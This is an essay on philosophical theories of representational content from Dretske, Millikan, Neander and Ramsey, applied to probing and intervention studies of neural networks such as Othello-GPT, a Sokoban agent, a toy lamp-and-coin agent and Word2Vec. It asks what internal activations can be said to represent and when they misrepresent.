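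None of this satisfies Dretske's strict definition, which requires a probability of 1. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the 1.7 per cent error rate of the first successful Othello probes as evidence that the network carries information about the board. If the errors fall evenly on the two answers, the probability of the fact given a "yes" is 0.98. This is good evidence on looser definitions, such as one that requires only that a state raise the probability of a fact.

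Dretske didn't simply count bits, because two states can carry the same amount of information on average and still differ in content. A state that is blank in 14 per cent of positions and never wrong in the others carries 0.86 bits on average, the same as the state that is right 98 per cent of the time. But the first makes the fact certain in most positions, which the second never does. Dretske points out that one can average the amount of information in the message that a grandmother has had a stroke and the message that a daughter is getting married, but one can't average their contents.

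The verdict also depends on what we count as the signal. Othello-GPT computes each activation from the list of moves by a fixed procedure. If no two lists produce exactly the same 512 numbers, the complete activation determines the moves and therefore the whole board. It then meets the strict definition for every square, and the same could be true of a network with random weights. Researchers are interested in a much coarser state, such as the activation being on the "mine" side of a probe's boundary for C3. That state does not quite make it certain that C3 is "mine". The strict definition is therefore too easy for the whole activation to meet and slightly too hard for the coarser state.

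### What a layer can add to its input

There is a more general reason for not being impressed by decodability. Write *B* for the fact about the board, *X* for the network's input and *A* for an activation computed from that input. Write *I* for the average information, in bits, that one carries about another. Then

*I*(*B*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *X*)

This is the data-processing inequality, and its proof is short. We can split up the information that *X* and *A* together carry about *B* in two ways:

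*I*(*B*; *X*) + *I*(*B*; *A* | *X*) = *I*(*B*; *A*) + *I*(*B*; *X* | *A*)

The network computed *A* from *X*, so once *X* is known, *A* adds no information about *B*, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

In Hex and Othello, the input contains all the information about the position, so no layer can contain more. The limit is lower in poker, because no activation can carry more information about an opponent's hidden cards than the visible cards and the betting do. The lamp-and-coin agent reaches its limit because S copies the lamp and so carries the same 0.71 bits about the coin.

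A network can still change the form of the information. The inequality covers what an unlimited decoder could recover, but a linear probe is very limited, so it may do much better on a later layer than on the input, as it did with the ball in Breakout. Linear probes are also much more accurate on a trained Othello network than on an untrained one because training made the board easier to decode. A definition based only on information does not capture this difference.

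On Dretske's view, cognition begins when a system discards information, so he would not have expected a network's layers to add any. Someone who glances around a room may see 28 people, and their visual experience then contains the information that there are 28, but they have no belief about the number. Dretske calls the rich form *analog* and the stripped-down form *digital*. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple along with its colour, size and surroundings, whereas the sentence "That is an apple" gives only the fact that it is an apple. To recognise the letter A, a program must likewise discard the letter's size and colour.

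This is a problem for probing, because the probe itself discards information. It takes 512 numbers and returns "mine", so its output is digital whatever the network does. To count as recognising that C3 is mine, the network would need a later stage that responds the same way to every position where C3 is mine, however much the positions differ elsewhere. The interventions come closer to showing this than the probes do, because moving the activation along a single direction changed the network's moves roughly as changing that square would.

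### Learning and the possibility of error

If information can't be false, carrying information isn't enough to make a state a belief, because beliefs can be false. Dretske compares beliefs to maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave it the job of carrying information about where water is, and a blue patch where there is no lake is a mistake because the ink has failed to do that job. Nobody assigns jobs to brain states, so Dretske proposed that learning does.

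A child learning what birds are sees birds and other things, and gets corrected until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske does not explain how this happens. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The same structure is active, with the content it acquired during the lessons, but that content is false of the aeroplane. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of its learning period.

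The proposal also narrows down the content. Anything that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, yet a child's concept of water does not mean *oxygen*. To explain why, Dretske proposes testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't respond to them, learning has not made the child sensitive to oxygen.

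Othello has a similar pair in "empty" and "not yet played", which coincide on all but the four starting squares. On the other squares, Dretske's theory therefore gives no ground for choosing between the two contents for Othello-GPT. The two do differ during training for a network trained on DelFlank, where trapped discs disappear and a square that has been played can be empty again.

The learning period needs an end, but it is hard to say when a child's learning ends, and Dretske allows that a concept may go on being refined. Whether the child is mistaken in calling an aeroplane a bird depends on when that end comes. It is a mistake if the aeroplane first appears after learning has ended, but if it appears earlier and nobody corrects the child, then the structure only ever carried the information that something was a bird or an aeroplane.

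A network's training stops at a definite update, which seems to make networks an easier case. But researchers choose the stopping point for practical reasons, and it would be odd if a state's content depended on their computing budget. The larger difficulty is that errors also occur during training. Researchers measure a probe's accuracy on the finished network, often in games of the same kind as those the network learned from, and still find some errors.

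On the strict definition, a state that learning recruits to indicate *F* must never occur without *F* during the recruitment. Jerry Fodor questions how often this is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that at the end of training Othello-GPT's "mine" state is sometimes active when the disc belongs to the opponent. Then it does not carry the information that the disc is mine. If we instead give the state a wider content that it does carry information about, such as "mine, or theirs in one of the positions that confuse the network", then it was never wrong, and we have not explained the errors we set out to explain.

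Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, illustrates it with a network whose "horse" activation sometimes responds to a cow at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations might conclude that the activation has two meanings, when it has one and the network is sometimes mistaken.

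Dretske might use channel conditions to set aside the confusing positions, much as an engineer sets aside broken springs. But he would need to identify those positions without relying on the fact that the network gets them wrong, or the definition would be circular. The encyclopedia raises a similar concern about specifying channel conditions for perception. It also notes that Dretske sometimes writes of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests that indication could come in degrees, though he never worked this out. Some relaxation of this kind looks unavoidable if the theory is to count any of the probed states of trained networks as representations.

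### Gaining control because of what it indicates

Dretske's 1981 account is mostly about the information a state carries. In *Explaining Behavior* he turns to what the state causes, to show how beliefs can explain actions even if nerve impulses cause every movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the theory with a rat in a box that has a lamp and a lever. Pressing the lever brings food only while the lamp is on. Some state C in the rat's brain is active when the lamp is on, but at the start of training C has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. Now and then the rat happens to press it with the lamp on and gets food, and gradually C comes to cause the pressing movement M.

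C gained this control because it indicated that the lamp was on. An indicator of something else, such as a noise outside, would not have been correlated with the food, and so would not have become linked to M. On Dretske's view, C then acquires the function of indicating that the lamp is on, and so comes to represent that it is on. If C later becomes active when the lamp is off, it fails to perform its function, and the rat has a false belief, or at least a primitive version of one.

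Dretske calls the lamp the *triggering cause* of the rat's pressing the lever, because it activated C. The *structuring cause* is whatever wired the rat so that C leads to pressing rather than, say, scratching. In Lockery and Stich's example, someone has connected a thermostat to a garage door. A hot afternoon triggers the opening of the door, but it doesn't explain why anyone connected the two. In the computer example in the abstract of Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. So even if biology supplies the triggering causes of behaviour, facts about representation can still be among the structuring causes.

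For a neural network, the current input is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's requirements in a form that suits machines. A type of internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, meets all of them. Some pattern in AlexNet goes with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights by which this pattern leads to the answer "panda" because the pattern goes with pandas. (Butlin takes this to show that the requirements are too weak for agency, and adds one that only reinforcement learning satisfies.)

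Othello-GPT seems to qualify for the same reason. Letting the "mine" state affect the scores of moves improved the network's predictions because the state correlated with the true position. But the published interventions show only that the state affects the scores now, while Dretske's theory also concerns why it came to do so during training. Researchers could look for evidence in copies of the network saved at different stages of training, by checking whether changes in how well a state tracks the board lead to changes in its effect on the moves.

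Dretske's theory does not count every indicator as a representation. One state in a Sokoban agent let a probe read which box the agent would move next, but edits to that state rarely worked. If the state has as little control over the agent's behavior as those edits suggest, it is an indicator but not a representation.

### A box that is about to move right

The path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in a Sokoban agent are a good test case for Dretske's account. Let C be a high value at a box's square in the channel for rightward pushes, and let M be the push. Edits to the box channels usually changed the agent's next action as intended, so there is little doubt that states like C control what the agent does.

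Indicating the coming push can't be what explained C's getting control, even though the push is what researchers read from C. Dretske allows a signal to carry information about the future, as a barometer does about the weather, but a barometer does not cause the storm. C goes with the later push largely because it brings the push about, so this correlation is a result of C's having control.

A better candidate for C's content is that pushing right from this square leads along an open route towards a target. Whether that is true depends on the walls, boxes and targets, not on what the agent does next. The reward also depends on it, since the agent earns points by getting boxes onto targets. On this reading, C is false when the route is blocked, even if the agent goes on to push the box right. The probing results don't test this reading directly, because researchers labelled each position by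 what the agent went on to do. A better test would use positions where the agent's plan is bad, so that one content is true and the other false.

The Sokoban agent also differs from the rat, which had a state that responded to the lamp before it learned anything about the lever. The agent started with random weights, and the same updates shaped both what activates C and what C does. One can still say that each update strengthened the effect of a state that already correlated slightly with open routes. It is unclear from Dretske's examples whether this is recruitment in his sense or only something like it.

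### Lamp or coin?

The lamp-and-coin agent is simpler, and we can calculate what explains its wiring. Let *q* be the share of training episodes in which the lamp is over the coin's door. At the start the agent picks each door half the time. When S is active, going left earns *q* on average and going right earns 1 − *q*. A standard reward-based update strengthens the link from S to "left" in proportion, on average, to the difference:

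*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

With *q* = 0.95 the difference is 0.9, and the link grows. At *q* = 0.5 the difference is zero, and the link doesn't change. Below 0.5 it is negative, and the agent learns to go right when the lamp is on the left. S indicates the lamp equally well in all these cases, but its correlation with the coin's position varies, and that correlation determines whether S gets control of the left turn.

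Dretske's strict definition of indication counts against this seemingly strong argument that S represents the coin. He says that learning recruits a state because of what it *indicates*, and S does not strictly indicate the coin, because the probability that the coin is on the left when S is active is only 0.95. The failures can't be set aside under channel conditions either, because they occurred throughout training. S does carry a full bit about the lamp, whose position is certain given S. Strictly applied, then, the theory implies that S means *the lamp is on the left*. In the one episode in forty where the lamp is on the left and the coin is on the right, S is true and the agent is unlucky. S is false only if it becomes active while the lamp is on the right, as happens when researchers switch S on by hand.

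If we relax the definition, S indicates both the lamp and the coin, and the calculation favours the coin, so the same episode contains an error. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation. The lamp-and-coin agent gives some reason to agree, because S correlates best with the lamp, while the explanation of the wiring depends on the coin.

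Dretske considered a similar case, that of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. A bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets could then be said either to misrepresent where the low-oxygen sediment is or to indicate correctly the direction of the local magnetic field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske concluded in a 1986 paper that nothing settles which description is right for a creature with only one way of detecting its target. He argued that a creature's internal state can definitely represent a distant thing only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting that thing. No fixed list of nearer signals then covers everything the state responds to, and only the distant thing remains constant.

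By that standard the content of S is indeterminate, since the agent can observe only the lamp. An agent that could go on learning to use bells, smells and footprints as signs of the coin would be a better candidate for representing the coin itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signals is eventually complete. This objection is harder to answer for a network, because its list is complete as soon as researchers stop updating its weights, and it may play millions of games after that. In 1988 Dretske dropped learning as a requirement for content in general, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. He could then no longer use his earlier answer for simple detectors.

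### Does a belief have a characteristic output?

In the rat and the lamp-and-coin agent, one state leads to one movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that one belief can lead to different behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If a state gets its content by gaining control of a particular movement M, that content does not help explain any other movement the state later causes.

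In Othello-GPT, the "mine" state for C3 has no output of its own, because which moves become legal when C3 changes hands depends on the discs around it. The natural way to repair Dretske's account is to say that learning recruits a state for a role in which its effects depend on which other states are active. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement, or any coherent alternative, could select a state for such a role. Neural networks weaken that doubt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together over a great variety of positions, and in Othello-GPT this produces states that jointly affect the moves, much as the squares of a real board do.

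Ludwig's other objection is that C's content comes too late to explain why C causes M. C gets its function only by coming to cause M for the right reason, so the link from C to M is already in place by the time C has the content. The link exists because C *used to* indicate *F*. Ludwig considers the reply that citing the content is a way of pointing to that earlier fact, but finds it implausible because we could mention the earlier fact instead. This is a serious problem for Dretske's project of showing how beliefs explain actions. It matters less for interpreting a probe, because a theory could be right about what states represent and wrong about whether their contents have any causal role.

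### Why should learning matter?

Dennett asked why the link between a state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same link. Butlin reports the objection and discusses some replies.

The quickest reply, which Butlin finds unsatisfying, is that too many things would qualify without the learning requirement. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. It seems wrong to say that thought governs what either does. But this reply does little more than restate the verdict that Dretske wanted.

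Butlin's second suggestion is that an agent should have some independence from its designers' knowledge, or from whatever information went into its initial form. This has some plausibility for the thermostat. Its metal strip controls the heating because it indicates the temperature, but that explanation depends on an engineer who knew that it did. The suggestion is harder to apply to evolution, which involves no designer with such knowledge. A defender of Dretske could say that selection among ancestors explains why there are plants wired like this one, while learning explains why this particular animal is wired as it is. But it is not obvious why this difference should matter to a theory of content.

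Trained networks acquire their internal states through learning. Researchers choose the data and the reward but not the weights, and they usually can't say in advance which internal states will appear. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This is surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial networks, and the systems in this comparison are plainly both artificial and products of learning.

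Dennett's question becomes sharper if a programmer builds a second lamp-and-coin agent by hand, with the same weights that the first acquired in training. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both agents. But according to Dretske's 1988 theory, only the trained agent has a state whose content explains why it goes left.

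## Millikan: content fixed by what a state's users were selected to do

Dretske's strict definition favoured the lamp over the coin because S goes with the coin only 95 per cent of the time. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what its users were selected to do and on what had to be true for them to succeed. The state doesn't have to make anything certain. She set this theory out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and has refined it since.

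### Proper functions

Millikan begins with copying. Genes are copies of earlier genes, and speakers reuse words they have heard. She calls a set of items linked by copying a reproductively established family. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, explains that functions are historical on this account, because they depend on the circumstances in which some copies survived and others did not.

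In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) describes the proper function of a type as roughly "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction". Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. A mechanism may even fail to perform its function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex usually goes off uselessly, but animals have it because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye.

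Thoughts are harder to fit into this scheme, since many of them occur only once. Millikan therefore applies the notion of function first to the mechanisms that make and use inner states. A mechanism in a chameleon's skin matches the skin's colour to the surroundings, which hides the animal from predators. If the chameleon sits on something no chameleon has sat on before, its new pattern still has the function of hiding it. Similarly, an Othello-GPT activation for a position that never came up in training could get a function from the mechanism that produced it.

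Nothing in a network obviously makes copies of itself during training. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that copying isn't needed for something to acquire a function, and that a connection in the brain can acquire one by lasting while its rivals disappear. I will assume for now that training counts as some kind of selection, though this is disputed.

### From a bee's dance to a content

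A honeybee that has found nectar performs a "waggle dance" in the hive, and other bees then fly out to look for the nectar. The dancer is the producer of the sign, and the bees that respond are its consumers. The direction and length of one part of the dance, the waggle run, guide the direction and length of their flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Millikan gets from such facts to a content. In outline:

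1. Find the consumers' function. Bees kept responding to dances because doing so brought in nectar.
2. Look at the past occasions on which it did.
3. Ask which relation between the dances and the world helps to explain those successes. The nectar was in the direction and at the distance that corresponded to the waggle run.
4. The content of a new dance is the state of affairs that this relation pairs with it, namely that there is nectar at a certain place.

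Millikan calls the conditions in step 3 Normal conditions. The capital letter matters because a Normal condition need not hold often. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau supposes that monkeys give their "eagle" call so readily that most calls are responses to clouds or aeroplanes. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

A variant of the lamp-and-coin agent shows how far this can go. Suppose the agent may open a door or stay put, a coin is worth 10 points, and opening an empty door costs 1. If the chance of a coin is *p*, opening pays on average whenever

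10*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/11

If a coin is behind the door only one time in five when a state occurs, opening the door still earns 1.2 points on average, so training would link that state to opening it. On Millikan's theory, the state would mean that there is a coin behind the door, and it would be false 80 per cent of the time.

Step 4 also requires a systematic rule for a whole family of signs. If a dancing bee turns its waggle run by 30 degrees, the place it indicates shifts by 30 degrees too. The Othello edits suggest a similar rule, since editing along one square's direction changed the moves much as changing that square's disc would.

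In the original lamp-and-coin agent, the consumer is whatever turns S into a choice of door, and training shaped it by rewarding it for finding the coin. On the successful occasions when S was active, the lamp and the coin were both on the left, but only the coin's position explains why opening the left door was rewarded. S therefore means *the coin is on the left*. If S is active when the lamp is on the left but the coin is on the right, S is false, even though the consumer responds to it as it should.

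### Signs that describe and direct

S could also be an instruction to go left, and switching it on by hand doesn't rule this out. Millikan's theory allows S to be both a description and an instruction. She takes an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what's in the bag, the mistake is in the bag's contents when it's a shopping list and in the list when it's an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

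Some signs have both roles, and she names them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call's function is to bring them to her, so it directs them to come and eat. The call benefits them only if there is food, so it also means that food is there. Millikan denies that this is simply a description joined to a command. A creature that stored the two separately would have to work out what to do from a belief about where food is and a desire to eat, whereas the chicks just come. The lamp-and-coin agent is equally simple. S means that the coin is on the left and directs the agent to open the left door, and no separate state stands for wanting the coin.

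Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably of this kind too, since they direct what a person does and describe the person's future so that the person can plan around it. This is a promising way to understand the path channels in the Sokoban agent. A high value at a box's square leads the agent to push the box right. The network also extends the route from the square where the box would end up, which is useful only if the box gets there. So Millikan's account, unlike Dretske's, may allow the coming push to be part of what the state describes, even though the state helps to bring it about.

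The "mine" state for C3 in Othello-GPT looks more descriptive than the hen's call, because its effect on the moves depends on the other squares. However, Millikan holds that purely descriptive states are useful only to a system that can combine them with its goals by inference, and it is unclear whether anything in the network's last layers counts as such inference.

### Where the producer ends and the consumer begins

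Goldstein and Levinstein apply teleosemantics to language models by saying that a weight configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the training error. Millikan's version also requires a producer and a consumer. The natural choice is to treat the layers before the probed layer as the producer, the probed layer's activation as the sign, and the later layers and the output as the consumer.

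According to Papineau, if a consumer responds to *R* with behaviour *B* in order to achieve an end *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* achieves *E*. This formula applies to three of the systems as follows.

| | Lamp-and-coin agent | Othello-GPT | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign *R* | S is active | Activation on the "mine" side for C3 | High value at a box's square in a rightward path channel |
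| Behaviour *B* | Opens the left door | Scores moves as if C3 were mine | Pushes the box right |
| End *E* | Finding the coin | High probability for the move that comes next | Boxes on targets |
| Condition *C* | The coin is on the left | C3 is mine | An open route leads right towards a target |

Training adjusts the producer and the consumer together, much as Millikan expects. On her account, the two have to be designed to cooperate, by natural selection or by learning. For example, speakers keep using a word because hearers respond to it in a certain way, and hearers keep responding that way because it often benefits them.

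In Othello-GPT it is harder to say where a state's producer ends and its user begins, because every middle layer uses the output of earlier layers and supplies later ones. Papineau allows for such chains. An edge detector in the visual system, for example, can supply a mechanism that recognises whole objects, which in turn supplies something else. But he relies on each component having a specific function of its own. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it has performed that function even if the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood. Training, by contrast, corrects Othello-GPT only for errors in its final output, so it isn't obvious what the sixth layer's own function would be.

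The experiments suggest that the producer and consumer roles overlap. When Li and colleagues edited the board state at one layer, later layers partly undid the change, so those layers were helping to produce the board state as well as using it. Late in the game, the legal moves often become readable before the complete board does, so some of the consumer's work happens before the sign is complete. The Sokoban agent's layers run repeatedly before each move and take their output from the previous pass as input. Filling both roles need not be a problem, since a person who writes a shopping list and later reads it does the same.

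Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics, like several other theories, can explain what a state represents only once a system is already organised to have representations, and so doesn't explain how the first ones arise. At the start of training, a network's later layers have no established way of using the states that earlier layers produce. A defender of Millikan could reply that the production and use of a state develop together, as updates strengthen a slight, accidental link between the state and a useful response. If so, there may be no particular update at which the state begins to mean something.

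Landau and Keren suggest that researchers could identify vehicles and clarify their content by tracing which components of a model act on which others. Millikan's theory gives a reason to do this, because the relevant consumer of an activation has to be part of the network. A probe is also trained to use the activation, but if it counted as the consumer, the activation would mean whatever labels the researchers had chosen.

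### Mallory on word embeddings

Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies the consumer-based theory in detail to one algorithm. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns to associate with a word. Umeå University (2023) announced a talk by Mallory with the same title. Mallory proposed to start with Word2Vec, an early and fairly simple method of making embeddings, and to indicate how the analysis might extend to other networks. The talk also addressed how to pick out the vehicles in a network.

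Starting with Word2Vec makes the division between producer and consumer much easier. In one standard version, the network looks up the embedding **v** of a word *w* and uses it to predict which words *c* appear nearby:

P(*c* | *w*) = exp(**u**꜀ · **v**) / Σ exp(**u**꜀′ · **v**)

Here **u**꜀ is a second list of learned numbers for the word *c*, and the sum runs over every word *c*′ in the vocabulary. The network has only one intermediate stage, so the obvious place to divide it is between the look-up, which produces **v**, and the calculation with the **u**'s, which uses it.

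Mallory concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. This is because the consumer's job is to give high probability to words that appear near *w*, and it succeeds if the embedding matches how people use *w* in the training text. On this view, the embedding of "goldfish" describes which words appear near "goldfish", rather than anything about fish.

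Mallory also distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features. Othello-GPT requires a similar distinction between the complete activation and the part of it that concerns square C3. Millikan's theory requires transformations of a representation to correspond to changes in what is represented. Turning a bee's dance changes the place it indicates, and transforming one embedding into another likewise corresponds to a change in what the embeddings represent.

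The same reasoning applied to Othello-GPT gives a different candidate for the content listed in the table. The network learned to predict the next entry in a list of moves, so perhaps its states represent which moves tend to follow which lists. But a more detailed explanation of its successes is that certain moves followed because they were legal, and they were legal because of who held C3. Millikan's theory favours the view that the states represent the board if the Normal explanation includes these facts about legality, and the view that they represent patterns in the lists if the explanation stops at the statistics of the text.

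### Fly, food, or small dark thing

Critics of teleosemantics often ask which condition explains a success. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Its visual state might mean *fly*, *food*, or *small, dark, moving thing*, and all three were typically present when its ancestors ate well. Garson and Papineau cite Jerry Fodor among those who argue that natural selection can't make distinctions this fine.

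Millikan answers that the frog's state means *frog food*, because catching a dark speck helped the frog's ancestors only if it was nutritious, whatever kind of insect it was. Explanations can therefore separate conditions that nearly always occur together. This gives her theory an advantage over Dretske's in distinguishing "empty" from "not yet played". The rules require a player to place a disc on an *empty* square, so emptiness presumably explains why a predicted move was legal.

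Her answer doesn't rule out every rival content. Getting food leads to absorbing nutrients, which leads to having more offspring, and selection favoured all of these effects. Papineau's appeal to specific functions is meant to pick out the earliest suitable effect. S has the same problem, because "the coin is on the left" and "the left door pays 1" were true in exactly the same episodes. One could say that the door paid *because* the coin was there, or equally that training strengthened the response because the door paid. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts don't solve the indeterminacy problem and proposes an "explanation-based" teleosemantics to deal with it.

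Millikan's account also risks including too much in a state's content. The frog needed oxygen and gravity to catch anything, but its state doesn't seem to be about them. One solution the encyclopedia reports is to count only conditions that are specific to the state and do not Normally hold when it is absent. This would also exclude working hardware from the content of a network's states.

That restriction doesn't deal with an infected fly or a nearby crow, either of which could mean that snapping does the frog no good. Karen Neander objected that Millikan's theory therefore implies the absurdly specific content *food that is not infected, when no crow is near*, and so on. Millikan replies that a state could have this content only if its producer had the function of matching states to such conditions, which would require signals that carry information about them. The frog's eyes receive no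 such signals. The same reply works for a lamp-and-coin agent whose doors jam at random. S would not mean that the coin is on the left *and the door isn't jammed*, because the lamp carries information about the coin but nothing the agent observes carries information about jamming. But this reply gives the producer a larger role than Millikan's early statements of the theory seemed to, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether she has changed her position.

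### Neander: what the producer responds to

On Neander's view, a perceptual state represents whatever its producer was selected to respond to. A producer responds to something when that thing causes it to change. A food's nutritional value doesn't affect a frog's eyes, so selection can't have favoured frogs for responding to it. The frog's state therefore means roughly *small, dark, moving thing*. It isn't mistaken when the frog snaps at a dark pellet, but it can be mistaken, as when a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand.

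Under this definition, the frog's state could represent the light reaching its eye instead of the object, since the light causes the state too. Neander adds a second condition. The state represents the object if selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Garson and Papineau describe a case very similar to that of the lamp and the coin. A rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. Two neurons, one active for red and one for blue, connect to a third that makes the rat feed. Eating red things brings a reward, so the first connection survives and the second disappears. On the consumer-based theory, activity in the surviving connection represents *edible*, and on Neander's it represents *red*. Garson and Papineau don't choose between the two theories.

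By the same reasoning, Neander's theory suggests that the content of S is *the lamp is on the left*, since the agent observes the lamp. But the answer depends on whether the environment's program places the lamp or the coin first. If it places the lamp first and then hides the coin, usually behind the same door, the coin has no effect on S, and S represents the lamp. If it hides the coin first and uses the coin's position to decide where to put the lamp, the coin is a cause of S, and training favoured responding to the lamp as a means of responding to the coin. Neander's second condition then seems to favour the coin. The two programs can produce identical observations and rewards, so no probe or intervention on the agent could distinguish them. On Millikan's theory, S represents the coin in both cases.

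Othello-GPT is a difficult case for Neander's theory for a similar reason. The disc now on C3 did not cause the list of moves, because the moves put it there. If a cause is required, a better candidate is the list's property that replaying it would leave C3 held by the player to move. But Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, and it isn't clear that the probed state is perceptual.

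She prefers her contents partly because they fit the science of vision, which generally holds that the visual system represents objects' surface features before anything deeper. Researchers who want to know how a network computes S may prefer *lamp* for the same reason. *Coin* is more useful for explaining why S leads to the left door.

Paul Pietroski argues against contents like those Millikan's theory assigns by imagining a species called the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an enjoyable brain state caused by red things. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept them away from the snorf. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the state means *no snorf here*, even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and couldn't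 recognise one. Pietroski points out that a kimu would run towards a red flag even in a crowd of snorf.

Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never think of something as food, because nutritional value is invisible. If someone began hiding every coin on the side away from the lamp, the lamp-and-coin agent would behave like the kimu and keep following the lamp without finding anything. We should expect this behaviour from an agent with a false state about the coin and no further training, just as much as from an agent that represents only the lamp.

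### Swampman

Millikan and Neander both make content depend on history. The best-known objection to such theories is that history seems irrelevant to content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical double. The double, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. On her theory, such a double has no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it has the wrong history. Many people find this hard to accept, because Swampman talks and behaves just like Davidson.

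In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the kind that psychology studies. We can learn about people in general by studying a few because humans descend from common ancestors and the same pressures have kept them alike. Swampman has no such connection with the rest of us, and he resembles Davidson for a different reason. Millikan also argues that nothing in his head works properly or improperly. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

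Her other argument concerns reference. Someone who thinks that Swampman has thoughts about rabbits might appeal to how he *would* respond to rabbits. Millikan asks which circumstances count, such as whether he may use a telescope, and whether he is in a field or at a testing ground for Disneyland's mechanical rabbits. Counting only normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because Swampman has no species and no past that could make any conditions normal for him.

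The second argument applies well to networks. Othello-GPT's weights determine what it would do with any list of moves, including illegal ones. To call a state mistaken about C3, we need a reason to treat certain lists as the ones the state is meant for, and the training history provides that reason.

According to the online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is like the theory that water is H₂O, which doesn't have to fit an imaginary liquid that merely behaves like water. This is reasonable for a creature as improbable as Swampman, but tiny networks can have the right wiring by chance. Suppose one weight decides whether S leads left or right, and its starting value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of untrained agents would then already favour the lamp's door. Millikan must say that S means nothing in these agents, although it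 means *the coin is on the left* in a trained agent that does the same thing.

The essay considers basing meaning on present structure instead, so that a state could count as optimised to match the world whatever its origin. Swampman would then have thoughts, and "1+1=2" would have meaning even if drifting gas happened to form the symbols.

A hand-built copy of the lamp-and-coin agent is a less extreme case, because it has a designer. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is its contribution to that. The designers need not understand the component. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because of mineral structures the Romans knew nothing about, but on this proposal the minerals' function was still to form those structures. If people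 use both the trained agent and the hand-built one to find coins, S means the same in each.

The proposal also lets content change without any change to the network. If someone started using the trained agent only to show which door the lamp was over, S would presumably come to mean *the lamp is on the left*, whereas on Millikan's theory it would still be about the coin. The paper counts the proposal's dependence on current use as an advantage, because researchers usually want to explain how a model performs its current tasks.

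## Success semantics: content as the condition under which action succeeds

On Millikan's theory, the states of two physically identical agents can differ in content if the agents have different histories. Success semantics keeps her connection between content and success but leaves out the history. On this view, a state's content depends on what the state would lead the agent to do now and on what would have to be true for that action to succeed.

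### From a chicken to a theory of belief

Success semantics comes from a few lines in Ramsey's half of a published symposium, *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). In his example, a chicken refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it leaves them alone. Leaving them alone is useful if they are poisonous, and otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggested that any actions that are useful if and only if *p* could be called a belief that *p*. He then set the case aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

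J. T. Whyte turned the suggestion into a general theory in 1990. People act on beliefs and desires together, so he replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. In his theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire jointly cause will fulfil that desire.

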